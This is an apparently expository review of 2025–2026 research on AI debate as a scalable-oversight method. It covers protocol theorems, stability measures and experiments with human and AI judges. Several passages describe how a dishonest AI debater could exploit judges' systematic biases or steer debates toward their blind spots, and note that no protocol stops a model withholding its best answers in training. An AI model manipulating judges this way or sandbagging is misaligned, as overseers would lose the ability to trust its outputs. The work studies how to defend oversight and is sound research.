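Bob also has to know what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving replied that the protocol assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. The mathematics represents these heuristics as functions that both can call, and measures Bob's effort by how often he calls them. The protocol relativises because the proof doesn't depend on how the functions work. Irving accepted that if Alice were a stronger model or a very different one, she could make arguments that Bob had no defence against.

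### How much Alice earns by being honest

In the flood debate, an honest Alice facing a truthful Bob earned 1 point. If she had lied, a good Bob would have held her to about zero. Her incentive to be honest is therefore about 1 point, while the last round has a stake of 6,400. Each extra round multiplies the final stake by 80 without changing the reward for honesty.

In the theorem, this reward is about 1/n of the final stake, so developers would need to run on the order of n debates to get a useful training signal. This is still a large improvement on the older recursive rules. If n is 6,400 and the full argument has n² steps with a single flaw, a Bob who picked subclaims at random under those rules would find the flaw about once in 41 million debates.

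### Making an argument stable by voting

Many arguments are unstable as people first write them. The paper shows how to stabilise them with a technique that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The technique has several parts do the same job and uses the majority result.

The claim in the earlier example depends on ten subclaims, all of which must be true. Suppose Alice can support each subclaim with seven independent pieces of evidence, and the rule accepts a subclaim if at least four hold up. If Bob gives each piece a 90% chance of holding up, the chance that a majority fails for any given subclaim is about 0.3%. The chance that at least one of the ten subclaims fails is then about 2.7%, compared with 65% before. The argument now meets the definition of stability with ε at 10%.

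Alice has to repeat this at every level, because each piece of evidence may rest on its own argument. With seven pieces per claim, a claim at the bottom of a three-level debate needs 7³ = 343 independent pieces of evidence. The general theorem is that if every human judgement in an argument has enough independent support, voting can turn the whole argument into a stable one.

The seven pieces of evidence must be independent. If they all come from one faulty instrument, they will fail together and the vote adds nothing. Formally, each piece must be very likely to give the right answer whatever the other pieces show. The protocol doesn't check this condition, and a judge can't establish it by asking more questions of the same kind, because it concerns how the evidence was produced.

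In the basic protocol, stability matters only for usefulness and not for safety, as Brown-Cohen and Irving prominently claim, because the protocol gives no answer when Alice has only an unstable argument. Voting complicates this claim. When Alice uses a vote to make an argument stable, the vote replaces the original question. If her evidence is not really independent, the majority can be wrong, and an honest debate about the vote will then reach the wrong answer. The theorem does not establish whether people can find enough independent evidence in practice.

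Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim in her argument. Irving explained in the comments that without this condition, the theorem would allow someone to rewrite the problem as polynomials, which would always supply plenty of independent algebraic evidence. This trick is close to the technique that fails to relativise, and it would not help a debater who couldn't evaluate the polynomials.

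### What the theorem excludes

The most serious restriction is on long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold. If a proof has 100 steps and Bob gives each one a 99% chance of being correct, he implies only a 37% chance that the whole proof is correct. Even a chain of two steps fails the test, since 90% for each gives 81% for both, which increases the error from 10 points to 19. Barnes pointed out in the comments that the definition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate.

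The restriction matters because the usual way to divide a long computation is to claim that each half is correct. Every argument that a person could check step by step can be divided this way, and none of these divisions is stable. Voting helps only if each step has independent support. For a step in a mathematical proof, that might mean several different proofs of the same lemma.

The guarantee also holds only on average over some collection of questions, not for each one. When a stable argument is almost always available, the theorem implies that Alice answers correctly at equilibrium with probability above 1 − 4ε. This bound is only 60% when ε is 10%, as in the flood example. It rises to 96% when ε is 1%, but all the wrong answers could still concern the same subject.

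The equilibrium is also weaker than in earlier debate protocols. In doubly-efficient debate, honest play works against any opponent. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then chooses the best reply. An honest Alice can still use one strategy against every Bob, but Bob's estimates are guaranteed to work only against the Alice he made them for, and he may need new ones if she changes how she argues. In 2026, Li and colleagues removed this limit and the reliance on averages, for the same class of stable arguments.

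## What was proved in 2026, and the limit it revealed

In October 2026, Li and colleagues improved on prover-estimator debate and proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better than theirs. Another result from the same year shows that the amount a judge has to read can be very small, so reading is not the obstacle.

### How little the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge must inspect. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript together, for the honest side to be able to force the right verdict. The transcript can be any length.

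Suppose a circuit of s gates solves the problem, where each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads this number and three more bits (the gate's output and its two inputs), for a total of log₂ s + 3. That is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and 43 for one with a trillion.

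The same trick shortens the debates of 2018, in which the judge could take polynomially many steps to reach a verdict. Alice also writes out the judge's computation, and Bob points to one step of it. This leads to the paper's main theorem, which states that for questions of length n, the problems debate can settle with O(log n) inspected bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a short hint that may depend on the question's length but not its content.

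If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read can lower this minimum by at most three bits. The paper suggests that about 20 bits would be enough for a million-bit question, however hard the problem. That is a little optimistic, because 20 is the minimum, and for a problem whose circuit needs n³ gates the proof gives 63.

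Nobody has shown that hard problems need many more bits than the minimum, because doing so would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If a problem required log₂ n + 6 bits, then log₂ s + 3 would have to be at least that large, so every circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared, the best proven lower bound for any explicit problem in NP was only about 5n gates. Even showing that a debate about a million-bit question needs 26 bits instead of 20 would therefore be such a breakthrough.

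The debaters in these theorems have unlimited computing power, and the judge follows a known procedure with no human oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both simplifications among their open problems. The judge needs to read little in this setting because Bob always knows which gate is wrong. With realistic debaters, most of the effort goes into finding the flaw.

### A repair to the 2025 theorem

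In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revised version of the prover-estimator paper to correct an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found and fixed the error, joined as co-authors.

The error lay in the definition of stability. The 2025 definition limited how wrong Bob could be about each subclaim given the answers to the others. The corrected definition limits the error in his overall probability for each subclaim and allows for errors that occur together. An argument is now ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in these overall probabilities change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Previously a number below 1, ρ now measures how much errors can grow, so smaller values are better. In the flood debate, where two of three records had to show an increase and all three did, ρ is 1.5.

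The correction makes voting less useful than it seemed. In the argument with ten necessary subclaims, each supported by seven pieces of evidence of which four must hold up, Bob could pick one subclaim at random and deny four of its seven pieces. His overall probability for each piece would then be about 94%, close to the truth, but his answers would always make the conclusion false. Voting protects an argument against scattered errors but not against errors concentrated on one necessary subclaim. Under the new definition, this argument has a ρ of 17.5, compared with 10 for the ten subclaims without the votes. A vote still helps when it decides the main claim, as it did for the floods.

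The repaired theorem is otherwise similar to the old one. At equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, compared with 1 − 4ε before. The computation the proof allows Bob now grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round. For a vote over 99 published papers, this growth alone multiplies the computation by about 10⁸⁹.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

The corrected definition of stability matches fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists had already studied. Li and colleagues (Jonah Brown-Cohen and the three people who found the error) built their October protocol on it.

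Alice supports a claim with q subclaims and says whether each is true. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, turns her answers into a verdict on the claim. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to all of them would reverse the verdict. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that leaves no sensitive block with a weight below 1:

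ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

This is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a sum subject to linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns weights w_B to the blocks instead and maximises their total, subject to the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim adding up to at most 1.

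In the paper's example, Alice, an AI agent doing social science, claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 are correct and support the claim. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to bring the number below 50, so every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers satisfies the constraints, and the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. If Alice is lying about the majority, a paper picked at random from her 66 has about a one in four chance of being false.

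Her claim is much more fragile if she says only 50 papers support it, because a single mistake would then reverse the verdict. The table shows how ρ depends on what she claims. The last column shows how the effect builds up if each paper's correctness rests on 99 further subclaims of the same kind, and each of those on 99 more.

| What Alice claims about 99 papers | False papers needed to reverse the verdict | ρ | Chance of picking a false one | ρ³ |
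|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support her, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 8 |
| 66 support her, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 59 |
| 55 support her, and a majority is enough | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 770 |
| 50 support her, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 2% | 125,000 |
| All 99 support her, and all 99 are needed | 1 | 99 | 1% | 970,299 |

The full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. With ρ rounded to 4, the 66-paper argument has a ρ³ of only 64.

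### The October protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining subclaims, the number of rounds d and the highest ρ that Alice may use. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true.
2. She splits it into subclaims and says whether each is true. If the rule applied to these answers doesn't give the answer she has already committed to, she loses.
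3. Bob solves the linear program. If ρ is above the agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
5. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the human's.

If Alice's main answer is false, some of her answers to the subclaims must be false too. Correcting all of them would reverse the verdict, so they form a sensitive block with a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in every round, so a false main answer loses a d-round debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, or 1/64 with three rounds and a ρ of 4.

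If the human judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. About 300 debates, each needing one human judgement, would catch a false answer 99 times in 100, while checking the full argument would take nearly a million judgements. For six rounds, ρᵈ rises to about 4,000 and the full argument grows to almost a trillion claims.

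The protocol can handle obfuscated arguments because Bob never has to know which subclaims are false. When Alice claims that a hard-to-factor number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, all ten subclaims have to be true, so ρ is 10. If the limit on ρ is 4, she loses immediately. A true argument with the same structure also loses, as it would have in prover-estimator debate.

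The honest Alice still has to know the answer to every subclaim that might come up and find an argument with a low ρ. Bob's linear program can also be hard to solve, because it has one constraint for each sensitive block, and an unusual rule with q subclaims could have nearly 2^q sensitive blocks. For a simple vote, though, symmetry gives the weights immediately.

### Guarantees for every question

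The October protocol gives Bob the same minimum chance of catching a false answer on each question, whereas prover-estimator debate gave only an average guarantee. In the July revision of the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Less than three months later, four of the paper's six authors showed that it was unnecessary.

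The October protocol also has a stronger equilibrium than prover-estimator debate, which has a Stackelberg equilibrium where Alice commits to a strategy first. She has to commit first because the proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed. In the October protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides, so it works whatever the opponent does. Alice can defend a true claim against any Bob, and Bob's sampling rule gives him the guaranteed chance against any Alice who defends a false one. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they do not prove it.

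The reward for honesty remains small. In a three-round debate with ρ = 4, a lying Alice might still win 63 times out of 64, so she gains only about one sixty-fourth of the prize by telling the truth. The reward gap in prover-estimator debate also shrinks in proportion to 1/ρᵈ.

### Why a better protocol needs a different assumption

The number of debates grows as ρᵈ, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can need far fewer if human judgement is a black box. Their theorem concerns an argument in which every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. To make checking as easy as possible, they have an honest Bob work with the judge. Bob and the judge see the whole tree of subclaims, may question Alice as much as they like, and choose each question for the human oracle after seeing the earlier answers. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human judgements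 are, they still need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgements. For 90% reliability with a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is about 51.

The vote over 99 papers illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose Alice says that 66 support her, and Bob and the judge have time to examine one. However they choose it, there is some group of 17 among the 66 that they have at most a 26% chance of checking. In a second world, people would reject exactly those 17 papers and judge everything else as before. The correct verdict would be reversed, but Bob and the judge would see no difference unless they examined one of the 17. Each further level of the argument multiplies their chance of seeing a difference by about a quarter.

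The bound is instance-wise, so it applies to each argument and not just to the hardest ones. It assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, because if they were all the same, one answer would settle them all.

The theorem also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate already needs only one human answer when judgements are certain, but Bob has to check the full argument first, which in this example means 970,299 claims. The theorem therefore limits how much work an honest side can avoid. A developer might still need few answers from real people if a model predicts most of them.

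Elizabeth Barnes had objected that the 2025 definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The lower bound means that this weakness extends beyond one protocol. A proof of 100 steps, all necessary, has a ρ of 100. Under the same assumptions, no scoring rule, extra round of questioning or better way of choosing subclaims will make it easy to check.

The revised prover-estimator paper mentions a possible way to work within this limit. The questions that matter may divide into precise ones, such as mathematical proofs, and ones that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as most empirical science. Debaters could then write the precise parts in Lean and debate the rest. Barnes's physics puzzles do not fit neatly into either group, because their arguments were long chains of reasoning in ordinary language.

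Li and colleagues also wonder whether Bob could help by exploiting the limits on what Alice can compute. In the October protocol, he doesn't use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Their main suggestion, however, is to relax the black-box assumption. They think it implausible that anyone could read the code behind human judgement, as the classical single-prover theorems would require, but leave open whether some weaker kind of structure would help.

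The proof hints at what that structure might be. In its second world, people reject 17 chosen papers and change their minds about nothing else, which is strange because real judgements are connected. Someone who rejects a paper because of its statistical method will probably reject other papers that used the method, so a few answers can be informative about many others. A protocol that relied on such connections could avoid the lower bound, but somebody would first have to describe the connections precisely and show that people's judgements follow them.

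### Checking without a second debater

In July 2026, three MIT researchers, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, questioned a different assumption. Debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, rewards that make them argue properly, and honesty from at least one of them. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that in some cases one untrusted AI is enough.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check all computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the checker has to verify them all. The MIT team therefore assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

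In the most efficient version, the AI carries out the whole task and records every question it asks the oracle and the answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so it can't change the record later. It uses an established cryptographic method to prove that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The checker then picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the real oracle. If ε is 10%, that means 20 questions, whether the record has a thousand entries or a billion. A record with more than 10% of its answers wrong would pass at most about one time in eight, and repeating the check makes this rarer.

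Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every answer gets the same weight. For the vote with 66 supporters among 99 papers, equal weights give a value of about 6 instead of 3.9. The more important difference is the AI's workload. The single prover has to complete the full computation, which takes 970,299 judgements in the three-level example. In the October protocol, Alice gives only 99 answers in each round and expands only the branches Bob chooses.

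The two approaches are also closer than their names suggest, because Bob only solves a linear program and draws a random number in the October protocol, which a simple program or the judge could do. The second debater's skill at finding flaws, which was central to the 2018 proposal, is unnecessary for arguments with a low ρ.

The MIT team also has a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle and doesn't require the computation to be robust. It works if a low-degree polynomial can represent the oracle's answers. This is possible for a database, but nobody has shown it for human judgement. The team describes the result as a step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, and human judgement might have this kind of structure.

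*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) relies on trust instead of robustness. It assumes that the oracle digitally signs each answer, as a doctor might sign each judgement about a patient's records. The AI can then prove that it used genuine answers, so the checker doesn't have to repeat any of the questions. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, this works for every oracle computation, however fragile the argument is. But it saves only the checker's time, not the doctor's, because someone still has to give and sign every answer. Trusted hardware could sign the answers of a model that imitates the doctor, but developers would then have to trust the model's judgement.

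Chiesa and colleagues mainly asked whether an AI could prove a claim without revealing the confidential data behind it. They showed that this is impossible in general without signatures, even with a second debater. For instance, to check a laboratory result about a secret molecule, the judge may have to ask about that molecule.

### Old limits and a surviving assumption

The October paper addresses several questions from AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems for applicants to the Alignment Project. One was whether stability was the right notion, and the paper gives a good answer with matching upper and lower bounds that both depend on ρ. Another was how to reduce Bob's enormous computation and how accurately Alice had to judge his probabilities. The October protocol doesn't use those probabilities. AISI had also suspected that the exponential-time construction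 of Bob was unavoidable. That may be true for prover-estimator debate, but the new protocol doesn't need the construction.

Researchers have made little progress on other items on the list. Debaters still can't offer counterarguments in the protocols that resist obfuscation, and there is no general method for telling whether pieces of evidence are independent. None of the 2026 protocols stops a model from withholding its best answers during training, or a debater from steering towards questions that people tend to get wrong.

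This is fast progress for a small field. Within nine months, theorists measured how much a judge must read, repaired the main theorem of 2025, replaced its protocol with a simpler one and found the limit of that approach. More of the work now happens outside the two organisations that started it. The February paper had two authors at the UK AI Security Institute, while the October protocol had none there and one at Google DeepMind. The institute still funds new theorems through the Alignment Project, which supported the MIT team, even if its own staff are not proving them.

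Progress has mostly come from better guarantees for stable arguments, and the class of arguments that debate can handle efficiently has hardly grown since 2025. Li and colleagues write that all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human judgement as a black box, and their own protocol does the same. Holland and colleagues allow the black box to return random answers, but their debaters can still learn about it only by querying it. The exceptions among the 2026 results don't help much with human judges, because the February paper has no oracle for human judgement and the low-degree protocol assumes a structure that nobody has found in human judgement.

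## Whether real arguments and human judges fit the assumptions

The protocols that resist obfuscated arguments assume that true answers have arguments of the right structure and that human answers settle what is true. How far each assumption holds is an empirical question. Researchers have published almost no data on the structure of real arguments. They have run many experiments on judges, but most test whether debate helps on average, which is a weaker result than the theorems require.

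### Which questions have stable arguments

Arguments that rest on many separate sources tend to be stable, as with the flood records or the vote over 99 papers, because a few sources can be wrong without changing the conclusion. A proof in which every step must hold is unstable. Most important questions mix the two. Suppose five clinical trials all find a drug safe, a majority would be enough to support that conclusion, and each trial depends on four steps, such as proper randomisation and accurate records. If the drug is in fact unsafe, at least three trials must each contain at least one false step. Checking one of the 20 steps at random then has at least a 15% chance of finding a false one. If each trial depended on 100 steps, the chance could be as low as 0.6%. So an argument can contain chains of reasoning and still be stable if the chains are short.

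Software, which the theorists often use as their example, fits the assumptions awkwardly. A program is secure only if every part of it is, and one wrong line can let an attacker in. Tests and reviews can provide overlapping support for the claim that a program is secure, but they may all miss the same rare bug.

Some statistical questions are unstable too. One example is whether the tallest of 8 billion people is a man, if half are men and the heights of each sex follow bell curves of equal width. If the two averages are equal, the tallest person is as likely to be a woman as a man. If men are just enough taller that a random man has a 60% chance of being taller than a random woman, the tallest person is a man about nine times out of ten. Wrongly assuming equal averages would therefore put the estimate off by 10 percentage points for a random man and woman, but by about 40 for the tallest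 person.

Nobody appears to have measured how often true answers have stable arguments. The datasets of obfuscated arguments that the theorists hoped to build also don't seem to have appeared by December 2026. Guan and Hou (2026) came closest to a test in *When Debate Fails*, where they implemented prover-estimator debate with small language models on reading-comprehension questions. To reflect the stability requirement, they had a stronger model check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. Repeated checks reduce noise in the checker's answers, but they don't make the argument built on those answers less fragile. They report that the protocol failed to produce truthful reasoning, but because they didn't measure stability, how much fragile arguments contributed to the failure is unclear.

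### Recognising independent evidence

Having many sources helps only if they don't fail together, and a judge may not be able to tell whether they would. In the flood example, insurers may use water-level measurements to decide which claims to pay, so an error in the measurements could also affect the claims, even though the two sources look separate.

Showing that two sources are independent is harder than showing that they are connected, because it means ruling out every connection instead of finding one. The opponent, Bob, would be in a good position to find a connection, but the protocols that resist obfuscation give him no turn to raise it. The October 2026 protocol doesn't avoid the problem either, because everyone has to agree in advance on a rule, such as accepting what a majority of papers say. Choosing that rule already assumes that the papers are not all wrong for the same reason.

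UK AISI included the independence of evidence among the research problems it offered to outside applicants. It also noted that combining connected facts correctly takes exponential time in general, so a judge who knew about every connection might still get the answer wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested whether judges can tell independent evidence from evidence with a common origin.

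Splitting an argument into pieces can also make it harder to judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Recursive debates similarly end with a person judging one narrow claim.

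### Random errors and consistent ones

If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If that chance drops to 40% because the claim plays on a common misconception, the majority will be wrong just as often, and adding more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

Even random errors by the judge increase the number of debates needed to expose a liar. In the three-round example of the October protocol, about 300 debates were enough, but only because the judge made no mistakes. If the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong at random, an honest Alice will probably lose at least one of those 300 debates. The developer then has to compare rates of losing, which are 1% for an honest Alice and at least 2.5% for a liar. By my calculation, telling them apart with 99% reliability takes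 about 1,500 debates. But no number of debates would be enough if people consistently accept the particular claims that Alice lies about.

Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes in a proof about a different set-up, in which one person questions one AI. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random and rejects it at the first failure. If one requirement in ten is violated, 44 accurate checks reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 1%. But an organiser who wrongly marks one satisfied requirement in 100 as violated would reject a correct schedule about 36% of the time over 44 checks. The theorem assumes a limit on the organiser's error rate that holds whatever the AI says. A consistent bias that the AI can trigger would violate that assumption. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only with models, so they have no estimate of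 how reliable people would be.

Prover-estimator debate faces the same danger. If judges find cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones, Alice can word her subclaims to take advantage of this bias. If Bob gives the true probabilities, he loses points when the judge disagrees. If he predicts the judge's biased answers instead, his estimates may contradict one another, and Alice can exploit the contradiction. Irving's less artificial example is automated safety research. Several organisations plan to use scalable oversight to automate this work, and people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

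### Irving's allowance for unknown errors

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a partial remedy that Irving proposed in 2025. It concerns M, the imaginary computation in the debate safety case that follows every branch of an argument. If people are consistently wrong about some subject, M has to reach its answer through questions about something else, which is a lot to expect. Irving therefore starts with a computation that would be safe if people made only random errors. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, measured over some distribution of questions μ, and that no one knows which ones.

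Bob then chooses a rule R that marks certain questions, subject to Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for a question x drawn from μ. Whenever a marked question reaches the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions. A true answer therefore loses, as a false one does, if no argument for it is that robust.

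In the earlier example, 66 of the 99 papers support Alice, and a majority takes 50. Suppose the papers account for 99 of 1,000 equally likely questions. If ε is 1%, Bob can rewrite ten answers, which leaves Alice with 56 papers and a majority. If ε is 2%, he can rewrite 20, and she loses her majority. With 10,000 questions, however, even an ε of 1% lets him rewrite all 66.

A commenter made a more extreme version of this objection, replacing the human judge with an oracle that determines whether any given computer program eventually stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on any one program, so Bob could change all of those. Alice could then win only if she could prove her claim without the oracle. The proposal seems to work only when the relevant questions make up a fairly large share of those used to measure ε.

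Irving saw a related difficulty in choosing the distribution of questions on which to measure human error. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most debates to those questions. Developers can observe which questions debates reach, and could measure errors on those instead. But those questions may be strange, and people's accuracy on them would still be an assumption.

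Bob's rule is also too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving adapts cross-examination to avoid this problem. A saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, decides whether to reject each question it is given, and is then reset to its saved state. Questions drawn at random from μ can show whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out a strategy for the entire debate in advance, and Irving did not know how to build one in stages, since different branches may put the same questions to the judge. He was also unsure how much of the guarantee would hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

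The commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on the same questions. Failing that, developers could raise ε until debate stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That would show how cautious they could be while keeping debate useful, but people might be wrong more often than the chosen ε allows for.

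The proposal is only for errors in unknown places, and developers can deal with known ones more directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a model to judge debates about mathematics. This judge, for example, must ignore persuasive language and reject any solution that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, because Alice might cite a theorem that doesn't exist.

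### Debaters who look for blind spots

Konstantinos Voudouris, the cognitive scientist on the UK institute's Alignment Team, has made the strongest case that judges' biases threaten debate. In a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026), he argued that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. He spoke again in London the following month. According to FAR.AI's account of the event, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), he found that debate can backfire when debaters do this.

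According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata) shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and calls urgently for solutions. The result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often trained debaters would find such errors.

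Splitting an argument into subclaims could make the judge's verdict less accurate. Suppose people judge 95% of narrow claims correctly but always accept a certain kind of false claim. If Alice is defending a false answer, she can make every subclaim true except one, then split that one in the same way until the only false claim left is of the kind people accept. The judge then never catches her, although someone who considered the whole question might have rejected her answer.

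Stability gives some protection against human error. In the vote where 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion, the conclusion would be false only if people had misjudged at least 17 papers. That is less likely than misjudging one, unless the 17 share a flaw that people tend to miss, such as a faulty statistical method.

As a remedy, Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury. He expects juries to help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that they can amplify an error that most jurors share.

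### Early experiments with hidden texts

Most experiments on debate have measured how often it leads an ordinary judge to the right answer. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues ran debates at New York University about a story hidden from the judge, and found that debate beat consultancy, the baseline in which a single adviser argues to the judge. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

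Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges became more accurate as language-model debaters became more persuasive. Under consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes this result. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges have reached up to 88% accuracy in experiments where they could not see the source text.

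These results are encouraging, but they come from tasks where a text is hidden from the judge, so a debater can supply a missing fact by quoting the right passage. The theorems are meant for judges who could look at everything but could not work through it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this by including tasks without hidden texts and using weaker models in place of human judges. On the tasks without hidden texts, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

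*Confirmation bias* reanalyses earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and concludes that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

None of these experiments measured the stability of an argument. 88% may also not be good enough, since Barnes and Christiano's physics debates often required 99% confidence.

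### Judges with false beliefs

More recent studies have deliberately used judges who are likely to be wrong. In the human experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to misjudge statements about how the United States regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with one copy making three short arguments for the true statement and the other making three for the false one.

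Judges were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, up from 41.3% before. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine ahead, so part of its gain may reflect an unusually low start. Judges were more reliable when they reported confidence of 85 or above out of 100, getting 75% of those judgements right, but these made up little more than a quarter of the total.

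I think this is real evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The judges also had to decide the whole question, whereas the theorems require good answers only to the narrow claims at the end of a debate. Those claims might be easier to judge, or a dishonest debater might have chosen them because they are hard.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether debaters can sway human judges by exploiting their biases. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to add length, add jargon, use a logical fallacy, or return repeatedly to information from the opening. Each of 369 people judged one debate. Across all four methods, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the side with the rewritten speeches by 8.6 percentage points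 (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way. The result therefore shows that people are susceptible to selected manipulations, but not how often a debater would find one. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some of that difference may come from the stories themselves, because the honest side went first in two of the four stories and second in the other two.

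A shift of 8.6 percentage points can matter a great deal when opinion is close. If 55% of people would judge a question correctly, a majority of 1,001 independent voters is right 99.9% of the time. If the shift lowers that share to 46.4%, the majority is right about 1% of the time. If the share starts at 90%, the same shift hardly affects the majority's accuracy.

Judges can sometimes resist manipulation. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Neither comparison shows that training judges would help, since these participants may have been better judges anyway.

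### Juries in practice

Carro and colleagues also tried some of the juries that Voudouris had proposed. When they combined the human judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Debate can make a panel of AI judges less accurate when the judges share a false belief. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. In three-judge panels, debate raised the accuracy of the copies with the true belief from 91.2% to 97.1%, but lowered the accuracy of those with the false belief from 10.9% to 3.9%. Both groups read the same arguments, and both became more committed to their starting belief. They may partly have been following instructions,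 because Carro and colleagues told them to speak from the assigned point of view, though also to change it if the arguments were strong enough.

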